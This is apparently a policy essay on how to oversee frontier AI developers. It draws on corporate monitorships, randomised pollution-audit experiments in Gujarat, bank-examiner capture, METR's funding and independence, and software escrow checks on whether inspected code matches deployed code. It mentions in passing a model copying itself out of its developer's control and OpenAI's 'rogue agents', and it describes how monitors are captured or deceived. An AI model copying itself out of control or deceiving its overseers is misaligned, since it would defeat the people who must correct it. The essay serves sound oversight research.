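Cooling-off periods have been standard in US monitorships since 2008, and OpenAI's protocols include them. But the Justice Department's version restricts only jobs at the monitored company, so it doesn't stop a monitor from taking that company's secrets to a competitor. Preventing that would require barring evaluators from working for any rival developer for a year or two, and many qualified people might then refuse the work.

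## Do corporate monitors reduce misconduct?

The best evidence on whether monitors reduce misconduct comes from US companies that settled criminal cases. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) found that companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than comparable companies while the monitor was on site, but most of the difference disappeared after the monitor left.

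### From settlement to departure

A monitorship starts with a settlement in which the company and the prosecutors agree what has to change and what the monitor may do. The two sides usually choose the monitor only after signing, so the company accepts conditions without knowing who will interpret them. Ford and Hess's *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* covers the whole process and is based on 20 interviews in 2008, almost half of them with people who had served as monitors. Ford and Hess could not interview any company officials who had been through a monitorship, so their account comes mainly from the monitors' side.

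The monitor draws up a work plan listing the people to interview and the documents to read. Some agreements let the company and the prosecutors comment on the plan first. The monitor's team then reads the company's policies, interviews staff and, under some agreements, tests the controls. Some monitors saw no need to talk to anyone below senior management. Others interviewed people at every level, sat in on meetings where managers made decisions, and visited branch offices unannounced.

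Next, the monitor sends the company and the government a report with recommendations. Some monitors first show the company a draft so that it can point out mistakes. For about the next two years, the monitor returns, often annually, to check whether the company has carried out the recommendations. The monitorship ends when the monitor and the government decide that the company has met the terms, which the monitor may formally certify. The government can often extend the monitorship, but Ford and Hess found that monitorships seemed to end on the original date.

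Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitorship ended on schedule in June 2007, even though misconduct had led to the chief executive's removal. In the final report, the monitor praised the company's reformed culture. That September, the company agreed to pay more than $500 million to settle allegations of illegal drug pricing and marketing, and some of that conduct had taken place during the monitorship.

### Violations before, during and after

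Gallo and colleagues studied 193 settlements that companies listed on US stock markets made with the Justice Department from 2001 to 2019. All were either deferred prosecution agreements or non-prosecution agreements (prosecutors file no charges under the second kind). Fifty-nine of the settlements required a monitor. Using a database of penalties kept by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, the researchers counted each company's violations of every kind from 2000 to 2019, not just repeats of the original crime. Employment law accounted for 37 per cent of the 8,820 violations and environmental law for 25 per cent.

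The study compared changes in the number of violations after settlement, rather than totals. If violations rose from four a year to five at unmonitored companies but stayed at four at monitored ones, the monitored companies would have had 20 per cent fewer violations than expected. The agreements lasted about two and a half years on average in both groups, so the unmonitored companies also faced the threat of prosecution.

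Before the settlements, violations in the two groups followed similar trends. While monitors were on site, monitored companies had 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than the comparison would predict, depending on which other settlement terms the analysis took into account. After the monitors left, the difference was not statistically significant. In the simplest version of the analysis, monitored companies still had about 9 per cent fewer violations, with a margin of error from roughly 26 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more. Some lasting benefit is therefore possible, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it.

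Gallo and colleagues calculate that the temporary fall amounts to 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. That figure seems too high, because they apply the percentage to the average company's 46 violations over the whole 20 years, though monitorships lasted 31 months on average. At the average rate, a company would commit about six violations in 31 months, so a monitor would prevent one or two.

Some of the other settlement terms seem to have had more lasting effects. After controlling for whether they had a monitor, companies that had to change their accounting or internal controls had about 26 per cent fewer violations after the agreement ended than the comparison would predict. Gallo and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of these terms, so the difference may partly reflect which companies had to accept them. Still, the result is weak evidence that monitors are most likely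 to have a lasting effect if they get the company to change its procedures while they are there to insist on it.

Gallo and colleagues think monitors work by changing a company's norms. They scored executives' unscripted answers on earnings calls for language about ethics and compliance, and the scores rose by 24 to 28 per cent at monitored companies. But the estimated rise was just as large after the monitors left, though less certain, so it can't explain why violations went back up.

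### Other explanations for the fall

Prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor when the penalty was large or the company had to change how its board worked, and less likely when the company had reported its own wrongdoing or had more independent directors. If the monitored companies were already more likely to improve, some of the improvement credited to monitors would have happened without them.

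To deal with this, Gallo and colleagues compared monitored companies with unmonitored ones of similar size, with similar penalties and boards, and found a 23 to 25 per cent fall in violations. The fall was 25 to 32 per cent when they instead gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones. It was 18 or 19 per cent, with weaker statistical support, when they paired companies whose settlements imposed similar compliance duties in similar words. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

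The timing also supports the view that monitors reduced misconduct, because a company that was going to reform anyway would have had little reason to resume misconduct just as the monitor left. Still, prosecutors may have insisted on a monitor because they distrusted particular managers, and no database would record that.

Monitored companies might also have fewer recorded violations because regulators inspect them less, since the database contains only violations that officials caught and penalised. Gallo and colleagues compared inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not rule out the explanation. Among companies that the agency inspected at all, the best estimate was that inspections fell by 23 per cent while the monitor was on site, about as much as violations fell. The data were too noisy to tell whether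 this drop in inspections was real.

In the same group, inspections were still about 20 per cent lower after the monitors left, even though violations had gone back up. Lighter inspection is therefore unlikely to fully explain the earlier fall in violations. But Gallo and colleagues had no similar test for employment law, the largest category of violations.

### The effect on innovation

After their monitors left, companies applied for 43 per cent fewer patents than the comparison group. Gallo and colleagues describe the drop as 43 patents, but their estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to a percentage. The economic value of the patents, measured by the stock market's reaction when they were granted, fell by 56 per cent. Both results pass only a loose test of statistical significance, so they may be due to chance.

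Monitored companies also spent less on research and development while the monitor was there, which could explain why patents fell later. Gallo and colleagues suspect that these companies avoided risky projects. Shareholders would see that as a drawback, but people who want AI developers to slow down might welcome some of it. Using press reports and conversations with lawyers, Gallo and colleagues estimate that an average monitorship directly costs $30 million to $50 million, or about 2 per cent of the average company's net income.

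### Why monitors drift towards paperwork

Ford and Hess found that monitors tended to check whether a company had the right policies and procedures, and seldom asked why its employees had broken the rules. This may explain the relapse that Gallo and colleagues later measured.

Many settlements require an anonymous hotline for reporting misconduct. A monitor can easily confirm that the hotline exists, that someone answers it and that staff know about it, but these checks don't show whether employees trust it. One lawyer who later became a monitor thought a rarely used hotline was a sign of a healthy culture. The compliance consultants whom Ford and Hess interviewed disagreed, because employees may stay silent if they fear retaliation or expect nothing to happen. The consultants would have used surveys and focus groups instead.

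The settlements rarely required monitors to examine corporate culture, so whether they did depended largely on the individual monitor. The monitor at America Online believed the role included reviewing the company's "compliance culture". Another monitor with essentially the same written duties found it hard to know what corporate culture meant.

Most monitors were lawyers, and many were former prosecutors. Ford and Hess cite a survey in which compliance officers with legal training mostly blamed misconduct on employees' ignorance of the rules, while those with a management background blamed poor leadership and pressure to meet targets. A monitor who thinks ignorance is the problem will naturally recommend more training and clearer policies.

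The company, the prosecutor and the monitor can all accept a compliance programme that looks good on paper, so none of them has much reason to ask for more. The company wants a monitorship just rigorous enough to satisfy the government. The prosecutor wants to close the case without facing complaints about excessive cost. The monitor wants to write a credible report and perhaps be hired again.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small number of interviews. Some of the sharpest criticism came from compliance consultants, who might want the monitoring work themselves. Ford and Hess also found monitors who did much more than check paperwork. One company's compliance officer got reluctant managers to accept recommendations by having the monitor include them in a report. This influence would also end when the monitor left.

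### Con Edison, Volkswagen and the attempt to change a culture

Con Edison, a New York utility, pleaded guilty in 1994 to environmental offences after failing to tell the public about asbestos released by a steam pipe explosion. The judge thought employees had known about the asbestos but had been too intimidated to say so, and imposed three years' probation with a monitor. Several months in, the monitor reported that the intimidation was continuing.

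By the end of the probation, the judge saw significant improvement, and Con Edison credited the monitor. But a few months earlier, the monitor had warned that managers were still afraid to speak up and that many employees expected to be more afraid once the probation ended. Within months of the monitor's departure, Con Edison was again slow to warn people about toxic chemicals, this time at a fire in one of its buildings. It later had to accept another monitor.

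The Volkswagen monitorship addressed company culture more directly. In 2015, the carmaker admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that, besides technical compliance, the monitor's work covered how Volkswagen was governed, how staff reported problems, whether leaders were held accountable for their decisions, and how open the company was.

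The monitor, former Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson, certified Volkswagen's compliance programme in 2020 after about three years. The certification is evidence that Volkswagen had built the programme it promised, but much weaker evidence that an engineer would now refuse to write such software, or that managers would listen. Martinez gives no measure of whether the culture changed, and notes that improvements under monitors often fade. Gallo and colleagues' figures don't cover cases like Volkswagen's, because it pleaded guilty and their sample contains only companies that avoided conviction.

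Martinez doubts that lawyers alone can diagnose a company's culture, especially when the misconduct involves engineering or finance. She suggests teams that also include experts on organisations and on the company's industry.

### Reports that other monitors never see

A new monitor could learn a lot from what worked at Con Edison or Volkswagen, but companies and the government rarely publish monitors' reports, and they often redact the ones they do publish. Ford and Hess describe several freedom of information requests to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2006 and 2008 for reports and related documents. The agency refused them, generally because disclosure would interfere with continuing enforcement.

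Most of the monitors whom Ford and Hess interviewed preferred secrecy. One thought employees were much more willing to talk if their words would not end up in *The New York Times*. Companies also worry about trade secrets. These are good reasons to withhold some details, but secrecy has made monitors slow to learn from one another. They mostly worked out their methods by trial and error, at the company's expense. Several wanted a forum to compare experiences, but others competed for appointments and had reason to keep their methods to themselves.

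The government did little to collect lessons from monitorships. Ford and Hess found no regular debriefing when a monitorship ended. Some civil regulators passed the monitors' reports to their own examiners, who used them to plan later inspections, but prosecutors had no staff for this. Monitorships became common around 2003, and Gallo and colleagues believe that their study, published 20 years later, was the first to measure whether monitors reduce violations.

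METR and Apollo can publish much more than a typical corporate monitor, even with redactions, so AI evaluators should be able to learn from each other faster. But engineers may be less candid with someone who is writing a public report.

### Companies that have not been caught

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily, not as part of a criminal settlement, so it is hard to predict whether Gallo and colleagues' findings would apply to them. The effect might be smaller, because there may be less misconduct to prevent and no prosecutor receives the evaluators' report. It might also be larger, because a company that volunteers may be more eager to fix what the evaluators find.

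Large companies break employment and environmental rules fairly often, whereas the most feared AI failures are rare and severe. A monitor who prevents a fifth of ordinary violations might be much better or much worse at stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's control.

Even so, the findings favour permanent monitors over fixed terms. If companies behave better mainly while someone is watching, monitors should stay for as long as the promises apply. Bank examiners, resident nuclear inspectors and METR at Anthropic already work this way, but Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI are far shorter than an average monitorship.

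A temporary effect might be enough for some promises. Larkfield's monitor, for example, would be needed mainly while the training run was paused. But Larkfield would have to protect the weights from theft for as long as the model was dangerous, and a single security lapse after the monitor left might be enough for someone to steal them.

AI evaluators may also come to focus on what they know best, as lawyers do. METR and Apollo employ people who are good at testing models and reading technical records. They would probably notice a flaw in a monitoring system that a former prosecutor would miss, but they might overlook the kind of intimidation that Con Edison's monitor found. The restrictions on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI's staff make that more likely.

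### Data that would test this at AI companies

To find out whether evaluators improve AI companies' conduct, researchers would need records from before the evaluators arrived, while they were there, and after they left. The records could cover safety tests that staff skipped or ran late, hours when monitoring systems were off, people who had access to model weights without needing it, and the time it took to fix each problem.

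To test whether evaluators reduce breaches, somebody would have to look for breaches equally hard with and without evaluators in place. Otherwise, good evaluators would make a company look worse by finding more problems, and its record would seem to improve as soon as they left. The incident reports that California and New York require could help, because companies must report with or without evaluators. But those reports cover only serious incidents, and there may be too few to reveal a trend.

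The small number of leading developers also makes it hard to detect whether evaluators reduce misconduct. Suppose a company breaks its own safety rules 12 times a year, and evaluators would reduce this to nine. The count could easily vary by three or four a year by chance. Researchers would need about nine company-years with evaluators and nine without to have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that much data from five developers would take more than three and a half years.

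Comparisons within one company could produce answers sooner. OpenAI could choose at random which of its training runs METR examines and tell staff at the start which ones they are. A separate team could later check the records of all the runs for broken rules. The end of Apollo's pilot offers a simpler test of whether good behaviour lasts, but OpenAI would have to let someone inspect the same records after Apollo had gone.

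## Can a monitor stay independent of the company it watches?

A monitor is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the company it watches. This rarely requires a bribe. The monitor may depend on the company for its fee, owe its appointment to the company, or hope for more work or a job there later. Even a monitor with no money at stake may grow reluctant to embarrass people it sees every day. Each of these routes to capture calls for different safeguards, and researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards.

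### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays a monitor comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants neither chose nor paid them.

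Under the old rules, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. For the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

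The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
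- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was widest for particles in chimney smoke, where auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit and the engineers found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers', so many auditors had apparently made up their figures.

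Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms. But some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, while 14 per cent of the engineers' readings fell there.

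The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). That estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The fall came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects the regulator's penalties, and honest reports seem to have changed behaviour at the plants most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant was only slightly over.

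The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because they came as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at every plant in the new system at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and if auditors weren't assigned, those who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

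Weaker evidence suggests that who pays the auditor matters on its own. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. But the payer was not assigned at random, so the two groups of factories may have differed in other ways.

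Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* says the new rules also provide for a set fee and re-checks. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that results could weaken if auditors and the people re-checking them began to collude.

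### Would it work for AI developers?

Large AI developers in Illinois will commission their own outside auditors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to the new one because it uses a common fund and government-assigned verifiers.

Random assignment would help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. If only three organisations were qualified to examine Larkfield, the fictional developer, it could build good relations with all three before one was assigned. Frequent reassignment would also waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works, as they certainly would at an AI company.

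Re-checks would be easier to adopt. Suppose Larkfield's monitor signs off on 50 claims and has softened its findings on three of them. A second team that re-examines ten claims at random has about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. A monitor that expected to lose its licence if caught might find that too risky. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team could similarly confirm the date of a safety test or the names on an access list. But if the two teams disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, that might be an honest difference of opinion.

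### Who picks the monitor

In US criminal settlements, prosecutors have usually had more say than the company over who becomes the monitor. Before the Justice Department issued guidance in March 2008, prosecutors generally found candidates they knew personally or whom colleagues recommended, according to GAO. The most criticised choice was John Ashcroft. Chris Christie, the prosecutor who picked him, had served under him at the Justice Department.

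At least 23 of the monitors GAO counted had worked for the department. They had left it 13 years before becoming monitors, on average, so most did not go straight from prosecuting companies to monitoring them. Some companies wanted a monitor with that background, while others worried it would make the monitor less impartial.

Such ties are more likely to make a monitor loyal to prosecutors than to the company. This lowers the risk of capture but creates a risk of favouritism and a narrow pool of candidates. The 2008 guidance was meant to make selection more collaborative and based on merit. Prosecutors followed it, but by October 2009 they had filled only four of the six posts created since the guidance, partly because it was hard to find qualified people without conflicts of interest. GAO counted where monitors came from but did not compare the quality of their work, so its figures can't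 show whether former prosecutors make more or less independent monitors.

### The hope of later work

Consulting firms that review banks for regulators often want to sell the same banks other services. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises many banks in the state, took action against three such firms in three years.

| Firm and year | Bank | What the department found | Outcome |
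|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2013 | Standard Chartered | After the bank objected, Deloitte dropped a recommendation on preventing money laundering from its final report | $10 million and a one-year suspension from new consulting work |
| PwC, 2014 | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | Under pressure from the bank, PwC cut a warning from its report on payments involving countries under US sanctions | $25 million and a two-year suspension |
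| Promontory, 2015 | Standard Chartered | Promontory softened its reports on sanctions violations | $15 million and a six-month suspension |

The bank had told staff to strip payment messages of details that might have triggered a sanctions check. In a passage it later deleted from a draft, PwC wrote that it would have run its review differently if it had known this from the start. Promontory, which employed many former regulators, at first disputed the findings, then conceded that some of its work had not met the department's current requirements.

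The cases show that reputable firms sometimes soften reports at a client's request, but not how often, since the department couldn't count the softened reports that nobody investigated. They also don't show whether firms did it for the current fee, the hope of later work, or both, because the bank was paying in each case.

Deloitte's settlement set new rules requiring consultants to disclose their work for the bank over the previous three years and to name, in the final report, the bank staff who had made substantive comments on drafts. These rules might have exposed the PwC deletion much sooner, but nobody seems to have measured whether they made consultants' reports more honest.

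*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), the best study of whether the prospect of a later job makes public examiners lenient, found little sign that it does. It compared state and federal examiners, who take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners looking at the same banks. The data did not support the idea that state examiners were softer because they hoped for jobs in banking. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy explained the gap better. This is some reassurance about government examiners at AI companies, although AI developers may offer them much larger pay rises than a local bank would.

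### Daily closeness

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to banks and were afraid to speak up, and whose findings were watered down by a habit of seeking consensus. One supervisor reported having seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

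Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of a new group of specialist examiners and worked on the team at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. In 2014, the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from about 46 hours of meetings that Segarra had secretly recorded. In one, Fed staff discussed a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander that a senior colleague considered legal but shady. They planned to press Goldman about it, then raised it only gently. In another, Segarra's boss pushed to change the finding that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest.

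The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for being too tough, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial. The recordings come from one examiner at one bank, so they are weak evidence about supervision in general, but they fit what Beim had heard from many people two years earlier. In both accounts, much of the pressure came from inside the Fed. Replacing the examiners at Goldman would not have helped if their managers still preferred to avoid a confrontation.

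Other agencies move their staff to try to keep them from getting too close to the companies they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaces its lead examiner at each large bank after about five years, and has moved some resident teams out of the banks' buildings and into its own offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Federal law also bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they recently examined.

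Two studies of private auditors suggest that rotating auditors helps. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese companies whose lead audit partner had to change after a fixed period. Auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. A departing partner has a reason to fix problems before a successor reads the files.

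Neither study was an experiment, and Gujarat is a counterexample. Its old rules already forced plants to change audit firm after three years, yet 29 per cent of readings were false. If the plant chooses and pays the new auditor, that auditor has much the same incentives as the old one.

Rotation would also cause problems at an AI company. An evaluator may need months to learn which logs matter and which explanations are plausible, and by then would be due to move on. Moving METR's staff from Anthropic to OpenAI and back would keep them from growing too close to either company, but they would also carry each company's secrets to its main rival.

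### METR's money and its ties

METR's evaluators now face some of the same pressures. METR relies on donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule seems to have become stricter. Barnes wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

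However, the companies do give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". METR uses this free access to their models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The credits that METR's attacker used up in March were worth about $600,000. If a company withdrew its credits, METR would not go bankrupt, but some of its research could become much more expensive.

Some of the donations are also linked to the industry. METR lists money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who backs that fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter. METR's rule covers employees, so it doesn't exclude gifts from investors. There is no sign that this money has influenced METR's findings, and METR has spread its funding widely enough that no single donor could easily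 dictate them.

Monitors may become more widely dependent on the companies they watch. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the next large source of money for AI safety research is likely to be people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares collapsed, the budget for scrutinising the companies might collapse too. Evaluators would also have a reason to want the companies to do well, which is roughly what a ban on holding their equity is meant to prevent.

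Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in established industries. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports this, because the honest auditors there earned nearly twice the usual rate. However, a central fund paid them, and their pay did not depend on whether the plant liked the report.

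Social ties are harder to remove than payments. The people best at testing advanced AI often trained together, live in the same few cities and have friends or partners at the companies. Barnes adds that METR competes with those companies for staff, so its researchers know that a much better-paid job may be available. METR has disclosed such social ties, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot mitigate.

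Disclosing a conflict of interest may do less good than people expect. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from writing a risk assessment that rival experts will scrutinize, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

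### The silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, raised a subtler problem because METR gave participating companies a "silent exit" option that let them withdraw without METR making the withdrawal public.

METR had an understandable reason to offer this option, since taking part was voluntary and a company might refuse to start if leaving halfway would look like an admission of guilt. But the option weakens the evidence in the published report. Suppose six companies join a similar exercise, and the two with the worst safeguards leave when they see that their findings are likely to be bad. Readers would see four fairly good results and might conclude that the industry's safeguards were better than they were. This could happen even if METR were completely impartial and everything it reported about the four companies were true.

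The option to leave also gives companies some bargaining power. An evaluator that has spent months on an assessment will not want to lose it, and may soften its wording to keep the company from leaving. Nothing suggests that METR did so. METR could reduce both problems by publishing how many companies started and how many finished, without naming those that left. With so few leading developers, though, readers might guess which ones they were.

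### Gyges's criticism and METR's record

METR's conflict policy covers money and personal ties, but it does not address Gyges's argument that METR is no meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* similarly argues that METR escaped dependence on a dominant funder but still depends on companies for access.

METR once claimed less for itself than its supporters now do. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Its role has grown a great deal since, but it still has no legal power to make a company do anything.

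METR's record of criticising Anthropic in public is the best evidence against Gyges. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to be much use in judging the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

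METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The review therefore embarrassed Anthropic without giving it any reason to withdraw the model, though METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report in response. Anthropic kept working with METR. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November, and by then its six staff had moved in.

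METR published both its original review and an updated one, and described how they differed. Readers can therefore see what changed after Anthropic responded. Deloitte and PwC had edited their reports without showing New York's regulator the changes. Publishing both versions is probably METR's most useful safeguard against softening its findings, and other evaluators could do the same with very little extra work.

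Gyges is right about authority, but saying that METR provides no meaningful check goes too far. METR has shown that it will say publicly that Anthropic's evidence is poor. It has not yet had to say that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to use, so nobody knows whether it would keep its access if it did.

### Which safeguards have been tested

Only one combination of safeguards has support from a randomised experiment with real auditors, and no AI company has adopted it.

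| Safeguard | Best evidence | Use at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together | Experiment in Gujarat, with a large fall in false reports | None; ARI proposes parts of it |
| Bonuses for accuracy | A jump in reported pollution when they began in Gujarat, without a separate control group | None |
| Payment by someone other than the company | Comparison of factory audits | METR's donations |
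| Rotation | Comparisons of factory and financial audits; did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | ARI proposes it |
| Limits on later jobs | Judgement; one study found no sign that hopes of a bank job made examiners lenient | OpenAI's protocols |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Judgement; a laboratory experiment found that it can backfire | METR's reports |
| Publication of reviews before and after the company's response | Judgement | METR's review of Anthropic |

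Most of METR's safeguards therefore rest on judgement. That doesn't make them bad, and refusing the companies' money is sensible even without an experiment to support it. But Anthropic chose METR, just as OpenAI chose the organisations in its pilots. No outsider re-checks their work, and redactions make it hard for readers to check it. If Anthropic agreed, a second evaluator with the same access could re-examine a random sample of METR's findings.

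## Is the code under inspection the code in use?

Even an independent evaluator can reach a false conclusion if the company gives it the wrong thing to examine. The auditors in Gujarat could go to the chimney itself, but someone who inspects software usually sees a copy and has to establish that it matches the program people are running. Software escrow agents have had this problem since the 1970s, and British inspectors also faced it when they examined telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

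### What a useful deposit contains

Programmers write source code, which people can read and change. A compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Vendors normally sell only the binary. In *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, Raymond compares the binary to a restaurant dish and the source code to its recipe. A customer would need the recipe to cook the dish again if the chef died.

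Source code alone is seldom enough to rebuild a program. *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, by Weigl, Binder and colleagues, says a deposit should also include the libraries (ready-made components that the program relies on), the compiler and its settings, test scripts, databases, documentation and licences. *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004), a legal guide hosted by the escrow agent EscrowTech, makes an exception for tools on general sale, for which the vendor need only record the version it used. However, old versions can disappear from the market.

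The agent should check the first deposit and the one that follows each update. The guide suggests that the agent notify the customer of every deposit. Then a customer who installs a new release but hears nothing from the agent knows the deposit is out of date.

To get the code, the customer tells the agent that a release condition has occurred. The agent usually informs the vendor, which then has perhaps two weeks to object. If the vendor objects, the agent keeps the code until a court or arbitrator decides. Some contracts instead require immediate release and let the vendor challenge it afterwards, which suits customers who can't wait.

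The customer also needs permission to use what it receives, because the vendor still owns the copyright. A good escrow contract includes a licence to modify and compile the code, and perhaps to hire contractors to do this. It normally forbids the customer from publishing the code.

### From a file list to a full rebuild

EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* offers six depths of checking, with prices for the simpler ones.

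| Check | What the agent does | Price | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Opens the files and looks for viruses and forgotten passwords | Free | Missing or outdated code |
| File list | Records each file's name, size, type and fingerprint | $295 | Whether these are the right files |
| Deposit analysis | Reviews the documentation, source code and third-party components | $1,095 | Faults that appear only when someone builds the program |
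| Build | Compiles the program from the deposit | From $2,995 | Whether the customer uses the same version |
| Binary comparison | Compares the newly built program with the customer's copy | Not listed | Whether a stranger could maintain the code |
| Test plan | Sets up a working system and runs the customer's tests | By quotation | Features that the tests don't cover |

Only the binary comparison directly establishes that the deposited code is the code in use. Weigl and colleagues tried one on aTunes, an open-source music player with about 82,000 lines of code. They had to use the same compiler version as the original developers, because a different version can turn identical source code into a different binary. They also had to ignore files that recorded only the build time. Everything they rebuilt then matched the official release, but they built only the Linux version, so files for other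 systems were absent from their build.

Even this deposit was incomplete, because on Linux aTunes relied on outside programs that it didn't contain. Another 71 files appeared to call web services, such as the music site Last.fm, which no escrow agent could store. A music player can work without these services, but a program that depended on one would stop working if the provider closed.

Weigl and colleagues also describe how a vendor could cheat by putting part of the program into a precompiled library and depositing that library without its source code. The deposit would build correctly and match the customer's copy, but nobody could read or repair the hidden part. To look for this, they compared the nine libraries packed with aTunes against public catalogues. Five matched nothing, but all five turned out to be tools for installing the program.

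### How often deposits fail

Most failures have more ordinary causes. A vendor may lack the source code for a spell checker that it licensed from another company, or the right to deposit it. Updating the deposit is often a low priority. John Boruvka, then a vice president at the escrow agent Iron Mountain, says in the company's *IDG research* that developers often forget to include build instructions and third-party tools.

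Independent data on failure rates are scarce, and most of the published figures come from companies that sell verification. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66 per cent of deposits were incomplete and 92 per cent needed further input from programmers. The company's *Escrow verification services FAQ* gave a higher figure for incomplete deposits, more than 76 per cent of those it had received for analysis. In a trade directory, Iron Mountain cited unnamed studies for a range of 80 to 90 per cent.

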